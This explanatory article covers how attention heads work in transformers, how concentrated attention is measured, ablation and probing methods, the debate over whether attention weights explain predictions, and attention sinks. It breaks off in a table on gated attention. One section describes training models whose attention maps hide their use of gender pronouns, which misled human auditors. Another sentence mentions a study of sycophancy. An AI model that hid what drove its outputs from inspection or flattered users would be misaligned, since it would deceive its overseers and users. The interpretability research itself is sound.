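# Concentrated attention in language models: what it predicts and what it explains

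## What is an attention head, and what does it mean for attention to be concentrated?

A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Most current models are transformers, which are networks made of repeated layers. Each layer has a set of components called attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the position where the model predicts the next word. At every position, a head spreads weights that sum to 1 over the text so far, and sometimes nearly all of that weight is on one or two words.

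These weights are easy to extract and plot, and older recurrent networks offered nothing comparable. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces much of the early enthusiasm for attention maps to the fact that the weights link words numerically, often in ways that resemble human reading. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether the weights explain a model's answers, for example whether a head putting 0.9 of its weight on "France" justifies saying that the model answered "Paris" because of "France".

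The word "concentrated" has two meanings here. A single head can concentrate its attention weight on a few positions. A behaviour can also be concentrated in a few heads, so that the model loses it when those heads are removed. Either can happen without the other, but evidence of one is easy to mistake for evidence of the other.

### From text to next-token probabilities

The model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words (a tokenizer might split "happiness" into "happi" and "ness"). It then looks up a vector for each token, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced a way of describing the next steps that much later work has adopted. The vector at each position is the start of a residual stream, a running total that every later component reads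 from and adds to. Leaving out a normalisation step, one layer does this to the vector $x$ at a position:

$$x \leftarrow x + \sum_{h} \text{head}_h, \qquad\text{then}\qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(x).$$

The MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately, and only the heads move information between positions. Because the stream is a sum, whatever a component adds stays there unless a later component cancels it. Each head's contribution is a separate term in that sum, so an experimenter can remove it.

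After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Researchers often report effects on the output in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. A gap of 2 nats between the logits of two tokens means that one is about seven times as probable as the other.

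### One head, step by step

Take a head at work on position $i$. It multiplies the residual-stream vector $x_i$ by a learned matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, $q_i$. For every position $j$ up to and including $i$, two more matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, produce a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. Later positions are off limits, since the model has to predict them. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of the key's length $d$, gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

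$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{n \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_n/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_O v_j .$$

The head adds the vector $o_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$. A fourth learned matrix, $W_O$, projects the values back to the stream's full width. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) write the operation as a similar sum to show what each earlier position $j$ contributes, which is the vector $W_O v_j$ scaled by the weight $\alpha_{ij}$.

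Suppose the head can attend to three positions, with scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 7, 2 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 10, gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to all three would leave the weights unchanged. The weights also have to sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant. This helps to explain why many heads put their spare weight on an attention sink, usually the first token, and pass on little information from it.

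### Where a head reads and what it writes

Of the four matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect only the attention weights, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ affect only the content that moves. Elhage and colleagues therefore group them in pairs. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the QK circuit, which determines where the head reads. The product $W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes, given where it reads. They justify this split with a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record every head's attention weights, then run again with those weights frozen. In a model that has only attention layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, computed through the OV circuits without running the QK circuits again.

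This split can cause a head to promote the wrong word. In their one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues describe heads that read from "keep" and raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep". But the OV circuit receives only "keep" and has no information about which preposition came last, so it has to raise the probability of "mind" and "bay" in both places. This also makes the model more likely to produce "keep … in bay". A map of the attention weights would look equally sensible for the right and wrong completions.

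Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, separated the two circuits in models of three to four billion parameters. Their prompts list sentences with invented labels (complaints go with "bar", compliments with "foo") and end with a new sentence for the model to label. They altered copies of a prompt and transplanted parts of the model's internal state from the altered run into the original one. In Qwen3-4B, swapping the two labels throughout moved the answer by 7.18 nats, and transplanting just the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of that shift. On a shorter prompt, replacing one example sentence with one of the opposite class moved the answer by 2.87 nats, and transplanting the keys at the label tokens reproduced 2.35 of that. The values, which the head copies, carry the label's identity, while the keys, which help determine where the head attends,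 carry the class of the example sentence.

### Induction heads

The best-studied type of attention head, the induction head, completes repeated sequences. If token A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines these heads by their behaviour on random tokens repeated in the same order, where knowledge of language doesn't help predict the next token. The head must put its attention weight on the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Prefix matching depends on the QK circuit and copying on the OV circuit, so a head can pass one test and fail the other.

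In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head predicts "sat" by attending from the second "cat" to the earlier "sat". The word "sat" doesn't itself resemble "cat", so the induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. That head reads from the token before each token and writes what it finds into the residual stream, so the vector at "sat" records that "cat" came just before. The induction head builds its keys from these records. Its query at the second "cat" matches the key at "sat", so it puts most of its weight there, and its OV circuit copies "sat" into the prediction. When the current token has not occurred earlier, the induction head attends to the first token and has little effect. Retrieval heads also copy from the context, finding an answer somewhere in a long text.

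Elhage and colleagues use the induction head to show that attention patterns can both inform and mislead. For a fair number of tokens, "the head attended to this word and predicted that it would recur" is a decent account of what the model did. But the pattern doesn't show the previous-token head, which the induction head needs to find the match. Someone looking at the previous-token head's own pattern would see weight on the neighbouring word and probably conclude that the head handles pairs of adjacent words.

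### Measuring concentration within a head

The usual measure is the Shannon entropy of the weights,

$$H = -\sum_j \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j .$$

Entropy ranges from 0, when all the weight is on one position, to $\ln n$, when the head spreads it evenly over $n$ positions (*Attention mechanisms in neural networks*, 2026). Low entropy therefore means concentrated attention. The main alternative is the sum of squared weights, $\sum_j \alpha_j^2$, which is higher when attention is more concentrated. It is $1/n$ when the weight is spread evenly and 1 when it is all on one position.

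| Weights | Entropy (nats) | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| one third on each of 3 positions | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| one quarter on each of 4 positions | 1.39 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 on one position, 0.003 on each of 100 others | 1.99 | 0.49 |

For the three-position head with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80, and the sum of squares is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. Both measures rank it as more concentrated than equal thirds, but they disagree on the last two rows. The head with the long tail is more diffuse than the other by entropy but much sharper by the sum of squares, because a hundred tiny weights add almost nothing to the sum once they are squared. Anyone who reports that "sharp attention" is associated with some outcome therefore needs to state which measure they used.

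The sum of squares also indicates how sensitive the weights are to small changes in the scores, and *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) builds on this connection. The matrix of derivatives of the weights with respect to the scores is $\text{diag}(\alpha) - \alpha\alpha^\top$, and its diagonal adds up to $\sum_j \alpha_j - \sum_j \alpha_j^2 = 1 - \sum_j \alpha_j^2$. This total is 0.46 for the uneven three-position head and 0.67 for equal thirds. The weights of a concentrated head would therefore shift less if its scores changed slightly.

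Three choices of method can change the measured entropy considerably. The first is whether to adjust for length, since the maximum entropy grows with the number of visible positions, $n$. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) divides the entropy by $\ln n$, so 0.80 nats becomes 0.73 for a head that sees three positions and 0.12 for a head that sees a thousand. The second is when to average. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* averages the weights of all the heads in a layer and then computes the entropy, whereas Ostmeier and colleagues measure each head and then average the results. If two heads each put all their weight on a different word, each has zero entropy, but their averaged weights are 0.5 and 0.5, which give an entropy of 0.69 nats. The third is whether to include the attention sink at the first token. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the heads of Llama-3.1-8B had a mean entropy of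 1.21 nats with the first token included and 2.61 nats without it.

### Ablation, and concentration across heads

To find out whether a head matters, researchers remove it and see how the model's behavior changes. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, while mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of texts. Suppose a head adds between 4.8 and 5.2 along some direction in the residual stream, depending on the text. Zero ablation removes the whole contribution, which gives later layers an input unlike those they received in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Mean ablation keeps the average of about 5 and removes only the variation between texts, which is usually the part of interest. However, it will miss a constant contribution that the model depends on.

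Removing random heads can also do harm, so a good ablation has a control. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, screened for heads with induction-like attention, zeroed them, and compared the damage with that from zeroing an equal number of random heads in the same layers. In every model tested, from 51 million to 7 billion parameters, a group of three to six heads was necessary for the behaviour. Same-layer controls can mislead when the group is large. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a cluster of 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B whose ablation destroyed 97.1% of the measured effect. The same-layer control destroyed 90.5%, but it shared 222 heads with the cluster because those layers had too few others. A control of equal size drawn from heads outside the cluster destroyed 2.9%.

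Ablation can also measure how many heads a behaviour depends on. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) removes heads one after another, the most damaging first, and counts how many removals it takes to lose 80% of the performance on a task. A low count on this measure, called heads-to-80%, means the behaviour is concentrated in a few heads. On repeated random sequences, the count was 22 and 28 for two of the larger Pythia models and between 2 and 6 for three Qwen2.5 models. These figures are not directly comparable with Xu's three to six heads, because Xu scored accuracy and Venkatesh scored the model's loss on the right token, where lower is better. That loss can stay well below the level of random guessing even after the right token is no longer the model's top guess.

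The count depends on the order in which heads are removed and on whether other heads can do the same job. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect but removing both has a large effect, so testing heads one at a time can make an essential function look unimportant.

The two meanings of concentration can be far apart. Suppose two models read a ten-word film review and both favour "good" over "bad" by 2 nats.

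| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that contribute | 10, each adding 0.2 nats | 1, adding 2 nats |
| Weights of each such head | 0.91 on "delightful", 0.01 on each other word | 0.1 on every word |
| Entropy of each such head | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| Heads to remove for 80% damage | 8 | 1 |

Every head in model A is sharply focused, yet no single one matters much. Model B depends entirely on one head that averages the tone of the whole review, and its attention map is a uniform grey. (The example assumes that effects simply add up and that no other head steps in.)

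Real models come close to both cases. Gao and Gao found about ninety heads that read the labels in Qwen3-4B. A single head's attention pattern is enough to tell the two classes apart, but no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats, so an answer that wins by 1.3 nats needs at least seven of them. The other case appears in *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear). It describes a head that mattered when ablated, although none of six descriptive metrics, including attention entropy, had marked it as notable.

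In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that makes predictions from tables of numbers rather than text and has three heads per layer. On a simple arithmetic task, two of the heads in its first layer were equally concentrated, with a normalised entropy of 0.22. Removing one changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, the largest effect of any head on that task, while removing the other changed almost nothing. This pair shows that a concentrated head need not be important, although the study's two synthetic datasets cannot establish how common such pairs are.

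### Probes and AUROC

In much of the practical work on attention, researchers skip ablation and test only whether something inside the model predicts something about its output, such as whether an answer is correct. One method is to train a probe, a small classifier, on the model's internal values with labelled examples. Ostmeier and colleagues train a probe that takes the attention spread of every head and learns how much each should count. They also test a score that needs no training or labels, the plain average of the same numbers. A probe usually does better than a training-free score on data like its training data, but it can also rely on quirks of that data. Its success shows only that the information is present inside the model, which may not use it.

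The standard measure for either method is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only ranking, so it doesn't determine what score threshold to use. When positive cases are rare, a method with a respectable AUROC can still produce many false alarms.

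### Correlation, cause and explanation

Suppose that, at the second "cat" in the earlier example, a head puts most of its weight on "sat" and the model then writes "sat". We could make three different claims about this, and each would need its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that attention correlates with the output. For example, across many texts, when this head attends sharply to the token after an earlier match, the model tends to repeat that token. Observation is enough to establish such a correlation, which can be useful on its own. Ostmeier and colleagues' training-free score, for instance, distinguished correct answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.736. But repetition in the text could be producing both the sharp attention and the repeated word, while some other component does the copying.

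Testing the stronger claim that the head causes the output requires an intervention, such as ablating the head. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 head ablations across 34 models. They rate their evidence that induction heads drive most learning from context as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models.

A stronger claim still is that the attention pattern explains the output, for example that the model wrote "sat" because the head was reading from "sat". Ablation does not settle this, because it removes what the head writes along with where it reads. If a head writes almost the same vector wherever it looks, setting its output to zero could change the model's output a lot even though its attention pattern has little effect. The direct test is to change the attention weights while keeping the values fixed, and see whether the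 output changes accordingly. Kadem and Zheng distinguish plausible explanations, which look sensible to a person, from faithful ones, which reflect what actually drove the model and so correctly predict what will happen when someone interferes with it. The weight on "sat" offers a plausible explanation, but whether it is faithful depends on the result of that test.

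## Do attention weights explain a model's prediction?

The debate over this question began in 2019, and most of its experiments used small text classifiers that are now outdated. They were built around a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time and carries a running state forward. This was usually a bidirectional LSTM, which reads in both directions and produces one vector, a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer then gave each hidden state $h_i$ a weight $\alpha_i$, and a linear layer turned the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i h_i$ into a prediction, such as whether a film review was positive. These models had one set of attention weights per text, and everything that reached the output passed through those weights, so they should be most likely to explain predictions in models like these.

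The dispute is mainly about whether the weights are faithful to what drove the prediction, not just plausible to a reader. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, point out that an explanation can be faithful even when the prediction is wrong. If a classifier labels a rave review negative because of the word "not", highlighting "not" is faithful. Highlighting "delightful" in a review that the classifier correctly labels positive is plausible, but unfaithful if the classifier relied on the reviewer's name.

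### Agreement with other measures of importance

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and that a different set of weights should give a different prediction. They tested both conditions on ten datasets, including film reviews, news articles, hospital discharge summaries and question answering.

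To test the first condition, they compared attention weights with two other measures. One was the gradient, which is how quickly the output changes as a word's input changes, computed with the attention weights held fixed. The other was leave-one-out, which is how far the output moves when the word is deleted. They compared the word rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB film reviews, the average $\tau$ between attention and gradients was 0.37, so the two rankings put a little over two thirds of word pairs in the same order. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, the averages were 0.08 and 0.13. Leave-one-out gave similar results.

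The agreement was much better when Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that handles each word separately. Average $\tau$ rose to about 0.65 on both the film reviews and the newsgroup posts. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM mixed information from different words before the model applied attention, so that a weight on the hidden state at "waste" was partly a weight on the rest of the review.

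Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor leave-one-out is a gold standard. A long text also contains many irrelevant words whose ranking is mostly noise, which could lower $\tau$. But the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and those two agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average.

Serrano and Smith tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank by importance the hidden states that the attention layer receives, regardless of the original words. Their classifiers sorted questions into ten topics and reviews into five or ten ratings. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and compared the effect with that of removing a random hidden state. Removing the top-weighted state nearly always had the larger effect, which supports this claim. But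 the difference was often tiny, even when the top weight exceeded the random state's weight by 0.4. In models that attend to whole sentences, removing the top-weighted state left the decision unchanged in well over 80% of documents.

They then removed items from the top of the ranking downwards until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few removals. For comparison, they also ranked items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In all 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the other way round. In some models, a typical document kept its label until nearly all the items had been removed. Decisions flipped much sooner in models without an encoder, and there attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention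 is a noisy predictor of importance, which is consistent with only the weakest of the three claims, correlation.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace's test of their second condition gave the more famous result. They shuffled the weights of each text 100 times. For many texts the prediction hardly changed, including some where one word had held most of the weight. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between the two sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most 0.69. For many texts, the divergence was close to the maximum.

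One example is a negative film review that includes the phrase "what a waste of time". The model's own attention weights are concentrated on "waste" and the adversarial ones on "was", but the model outputs 0.01 with either set. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible. The main exception was diagnosing diabetes, where a few words in a discharge summary reveal the diagnosis. Moving attention off those words did change positive predictions.

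Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, showed why the weights could matter so little. Because they sum to 1, the final linear layer can move inside the sum:

$$w \cdot \sum_i \alpha_i h_i + b \;=\; \sum_i \alpha_i \,(w \cdot h_i + b).$$

The prediction's logit is therefore a weighted average of the logits that each hidden state would give alone. If a text has three words with separate logits of 3, 3 and 3, every weighting gives 3. If the logits are 6, 0 and 0, weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 4.8, but swapping the first two weights gives 0.6. The LSTM classifiers were closer to the first case. On correctly classified news articles, a single hidden state gave the right class an average probability of 0.89, because the network had already spread information about the class across the hidden states.

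Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the adversarial ones. One objection was that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched for new weights separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so the search had 179 weights to adjust to match one output number, and it would have been surprising if it had failed. Nobody had shown that any trained model would produce such weights.

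Second, the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first one false. If a jury convicts on fingerprints, and would also have convicted on a witness's testimony, the fingerprints are still why it convicted. I think this argument is right, but it only defends the claim that the model read mostly from "waste". It doesn't show that the output depended on reading from there, which is what most people who look at a heatmap want to know.

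Wiegreffe and Pinter also ran four tests. In the first, they retrained the classifiers with the attention weights fixed to be equal, to see whether the classifiers needed attention at all. Scores barely fell on the two news datasets, so they dropped both, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". In the second, they retrained the ordinary model with eight random seeds to see how much attention varies between training runs. It was stable on short film-review sentences (SST), but it varied so much on negative diabetes cases that Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights looked less impressive there.

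The third test fed the LSTM's attention weights to a much simpler network that sees each word without its context. This network did better with the borrowed weights than with equal ones, or with weights it learned itself. For the fourth test they trained complete adversarial models, each with one set of parameters for all texts. The loss for each text was

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

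The first term is the distance between the adversary's predictions and the original's. The second rewards the adversary for having different attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward. Here are the scores on the four remaining datasets (F1, where 1 is perfect):

| | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
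| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Adversarial models do exist. The IMDB adversary behind the last row scored 0.905, matching the original, with an average divergence of 0.615 out of a possible 0.69. But its weights were poor guides for the simple network, and the same was true on two of the other three datasets. Ordinary training apparently finds weights that contain some information about which words matter for the task.

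This is decent evidence that attention weights aren't arbitrary, but it isn't evidence that they are faithful. A second network makes the predictions, so the test can't show that the LSTM itself relied on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that the adversaries should worry anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention, and that people who only want plausible explanations have less reason for concern.

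### Training that hides what a model uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, also thought that weights edited after training prove little, because nobody would ever see them in a real explanation. So they trained models whose actual weights mislead. They chose a set $I$ of forbidden words and added a penalty to the training loss:

$$R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i\Big).$$

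The penalty is close to zero when the forbidden words get almost no weight. It is $0.69\lambda$ when they get half, and it grows without limit as their share approaches 1.

Their cleanest test was to identify the gender of a Wikipedia biography's subject, using labels that came from the pronouns alone. BERT, an early transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, reached 72.8% accuracy when the researchers anonymised the pronouns and 100% when they left them in. They measured attention from the special token that BERT uses for classification. With the pronouns left in and no penalty, the head most focused on pronouns gave them 99.7% of its weight on average. After training with the penalty, no head gave them more than about 0.001%, but accuracy was still 99.9%. The model must still have been using the pronouns, because it reached only 72.8% without them.

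In the LSTM, neighbouring hidden states carry the information from the pronouns. When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero after training, the LSTM still got over 99% right. The same change reduced the accuracy of their simplest model, which has no mixing between words, to about 50%. That model had learned very long vectors for the pronouns, so multiplying them by a tiny attention weight still gave a useful signal. Large language models often do the reverse, putting a large weight on an attention sink whose vector adds little.

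The penalty sometimes lowered accuracy. On film-review sentences padded with an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61% when the penalty pushed attention away from the review. BERT's accuracy stayed at about 91%.

To test whether manipulated attention would mislead people, the researchers built a classifier that separates physicians from surgeons, using training data skewed so that gender helped predict the profession. Three graduate students looked at highlighted words for 50 predictions under each of three attention schemes. They said that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and none with manipulated attention, although both models used gender. They rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, against 3.00 for the ordinary ones. Highlights from an adversary trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's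 method scored only 1.00, because the adversary tended to put all its weight on one uninformative word, which looked implausible. Three participants is very few, but a drop from 66% to zero is hard to attribute to chance.

*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) reports a larger study, with 180 participants, but it uses "attention" to mean saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. None of the five methods it tested uses a transformer's attention weights. People who saw these maps were no better at predicting when the classifier would be right or wrong than people who saw no explanation. This is a reason to doubt that heatmaps help people much, whatever produces them.

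Developers don't normally train models with a penalty like this one, so the result doesn't show that attention weights are misleading in ordinary models. It does mean that a low weight on a word doesn't prove the model ignored it. An auditor who didn't control the training should be especially careful about drawing that conclusion from a low weight.

### Attention has no sign

Attention weights come from a softmax, so they are always positive and can't show whether a word counted for or against a prediction. For example, a classifier might label a restaurant review negative when it praises the "good service" but calls the food "horrible garbage". The word "good" counted against that label and "horrible" counted for it, but a heatmap shows only that both received attention.

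Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this matters. Their test removes the word or image region with the largest weight and checks whether the model's confidence in its original answer rises. If it does, the item was lowering that confidence, and they count a violation. An explanation that picked supporting and opposing items equally often would fail about half the time.

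Raw attention failed on 31% of Yelp reviews, 28% of news articles and 40% of questions about images. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative while the weight cannot, cut these rates to 2%, 3% and 6%. Much of the gain came from the gradient's sign, since using the sign alone cut the Yelp rate to 16%. Failures also became more common as the researchers added layers, for almost every explanation method they tried.

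Removing words produces unnatural inputs, which can shift a model's confidence for reasons unrelated to the removed word. Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing items to limit this, though they accept that some error remains. In a violation, the highlighted word may well have had a large effect on the prediction. The heatmap is wrong only for a reader who assumes that highlighted words supported the prediction.

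### Training attention to be more faithful

One possible remedy is to keep hidden states from drifting away from their words. Tutek and Šnajder did this by adding a penalty on the squared distance between each hidden state and its word's vector. On IMDB, shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 by 13.4 points in the ordinary LSTM and by 43.3 points in the one trained with the penalty, while F1 with unshuffled weights fell only from 88.3 to 87.1. The new model's predictions therefore depended more on the weights. It is less clear whether the weights became faithful, because Tutek and Šnajder define faithful attention as attention to the words a human reader would consider relevant, which is closer to plausibility. A model can also be sensitive to shuffling even if its weights rank the words wrongly.

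Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, gave every word in the vocabulary a learned score that ignores context, and scaled the word's contribution by it. They then removed words in order of importance until the decision flipped. With one common type of attention, the scaling reduced the share of words they had to remove from 44% to 39% when they ranked words by raw attention, and from 32% to 17% when they ranked them by attention times gradient. But raw attention got slightly worse at identifying the single most important word, as removing its top-ranked word flipped 7.3% of decisions instead of 8.4%. Most of the improvement was therefore in rankings that use the gradient. They tested BERT only with an extra attention layer on top, and left BERT's own attention heads for future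 work.

The most direct approach is to train attention to focus on the words people highlight. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) did this for sentences that express how one person or thing feels about, or affects, another. It measured faithfulness by counting the words a reader would have to check, in order of attention, before reaching the word that most influenced the model. On one dataset, the count fell from about 8 to about 2 for correct predictions.

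On the other dataset, the approach made the heatmaps more plausible, but they were still unfaithful. Crowd workers preferred the trained attention 35% of the time and the untrained attention 18%, with the rest tied. But a reader still had to check 17 words to find the influential one, and would have passed over 69% of the attention weight on the way, which was worse than random. Zhong and colleagues suspect that people had highlighted long phrases, including words the model did not need.

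### What carries over to large language models

The argument about mixing also applies to transformers, probably with more force, because only the first layer's heads read vectors that each represent a single token. Heads in later layers read vectors that already contain information from other words. Tutek and Šnajder did some preliminary runs with deeper LSTMs, and the drop in IMDB score from shuffling attention shrank from 13.4 points with one layer to 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. They call these results far from conclusive, and stacked LSTMs aren't transformers, but the trend is what we would expect from mixing. Mixing is slightly less of a problem in current language models because they can't look ahead, so weight on a word may really concern something before it but never something after it.

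The problem of sign also applies to transformers. Their attention weights still come from a softmax, so they are never negative, but a head's OV circuit can lower a word's probability as well as raise it. Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that a second explanation doesn't refute the first also holds, because it doesn't depend on the architecture. Pruthi and colleagues already showed their manipulation of attention weights in a transformer.

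I'm more doubtful that the finding that shuffled attention barely changes the output applies to language models. It came mostly from tasks with two possible answers and long texts full of redundant clues. A language model has to pick one token out of tens of thousands, and often the right one is a specific word somewhere in the context. If an induction head's weight moved from "sat" to "mat", the head would promote "mat". There were signs of this in 2019, when Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that random shuffling changed the answers much more on questions about CNN news articles, the most open-ended of the tasks.

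Gao and Gao's transplants in Qwen3-4B are a more relevant test for current models. Transplanting only the keys changes where heads attend but not what they copy. Doing so reproduced most of the shift in the answer, so the attention pattern clearly affected the answer in that case.

The other big change is that information no longer has to pass through a single set of attention weights. A language model has hundreds or thousands of heads, as well as MLPs and a residual stream that carries information past all of them. One head's map could describe that head accurately and still explain almost nothing about the answer. Combining the heads into a single heatmap requires deciding how much each should count, which later methods learn from data. The erasure test also needs adjusting. Serrano and Smith warned that a flipped decision is too crude a signal when almost any change could alter the next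 word, so it makes more sense to measure how far the logits move.

Averaging attention over all heads is easy but can be uninformative. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) instructed a language model not to use a particular word and compared the cases where it complied with those where it used the word anyway. On the prompts with the strongest pull towards the forbidden word, average attention to that word in the instruction was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. Average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both. The paper cautions that attention weights show where information is routed, not whether the model uses it. That may explain the null result, but a few heads could also have behaved very differently in the two cases without visibly changing the average.

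## Why can a head attend strongly to a word and pass on nothing from it?

A head attending from position $i$ to position $j$ writes $\alpha_{ij} W_O v_j$, so an attention weight of 0.9 moves almost nothing if the vector $W_O v_j$ is close to zero. Even when that vector is large, much of its content may have come from other words, because earlier layers have already moved information between positions. Both are common in current language models.

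### The first token as a place for spare weight

Suppose a head can see three positions, none of them relevant, and all three get a score of −4. Each position still gets a third of the weight, so the head writes an average of three irrelevant values. During training, the model learns to avoid this by giving one position, the sink, a high score and a tiny value vector. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, calls this the no-op theory, because attending to the sink lets a head perform no operation.

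The first token suits this role in models where tokens can't attend to later ones. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later token can attend to the first, which can attend only to itself. If every text starts with the same special marker, the vector there is always the same. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token has much shorter key and value vectors than other tokens. Its key still produces high scores because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

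Sinks are very common. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which introduced the term, found that in 4,096-token texts the first token often received more than half of the last token's attention in all but the two lowest layers. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted only heads that gave the first token at least 0.8 of their weight on average. In Llama 3.1, 46% of heads met this stricter threshold in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion one and 78% in the 405-billion one. Softmax may not be the only cause, since *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar pull toward the first token in Mamba, a design without softmax attention.

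Removing the sink can severely degrade a model. Barbero and colleagues trained small models on inputs that always began with a marker. When they removed the marker at test time, the sinks vanished and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed marker formed a weaker sink on whichever token came first, and its loss was about the same with or without a marker. One reason for the damage is that a head's attention weights must sum to 1. If a head gives 0.8 to the first token and 0.15 and 0.05 to two others, deleting the first token raises those two weights to 0.75 and 0.25, so each word contributes five times as much.

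A sink's contribution is small but not always zero. Su and colleagues describe evidence that sinks add nearly the same vector at every position in every text, and so act like a constant bias. The model could depend on that bias even though it carries no information about the text. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent analysis arguing that the sink encodes global information that shapes the output, so "carries nothing" may be too strong for some models.

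### Giving heads another way to do nothing

If heads use sinks because they have no off switch, adding one should make the sinks go away. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this by multiplying each head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1, computed from the vector at the current position. They also tried weaker gates, on models with 15 billion parameters:

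| Gate | Average weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| On each number in a head's output | 4.8% |
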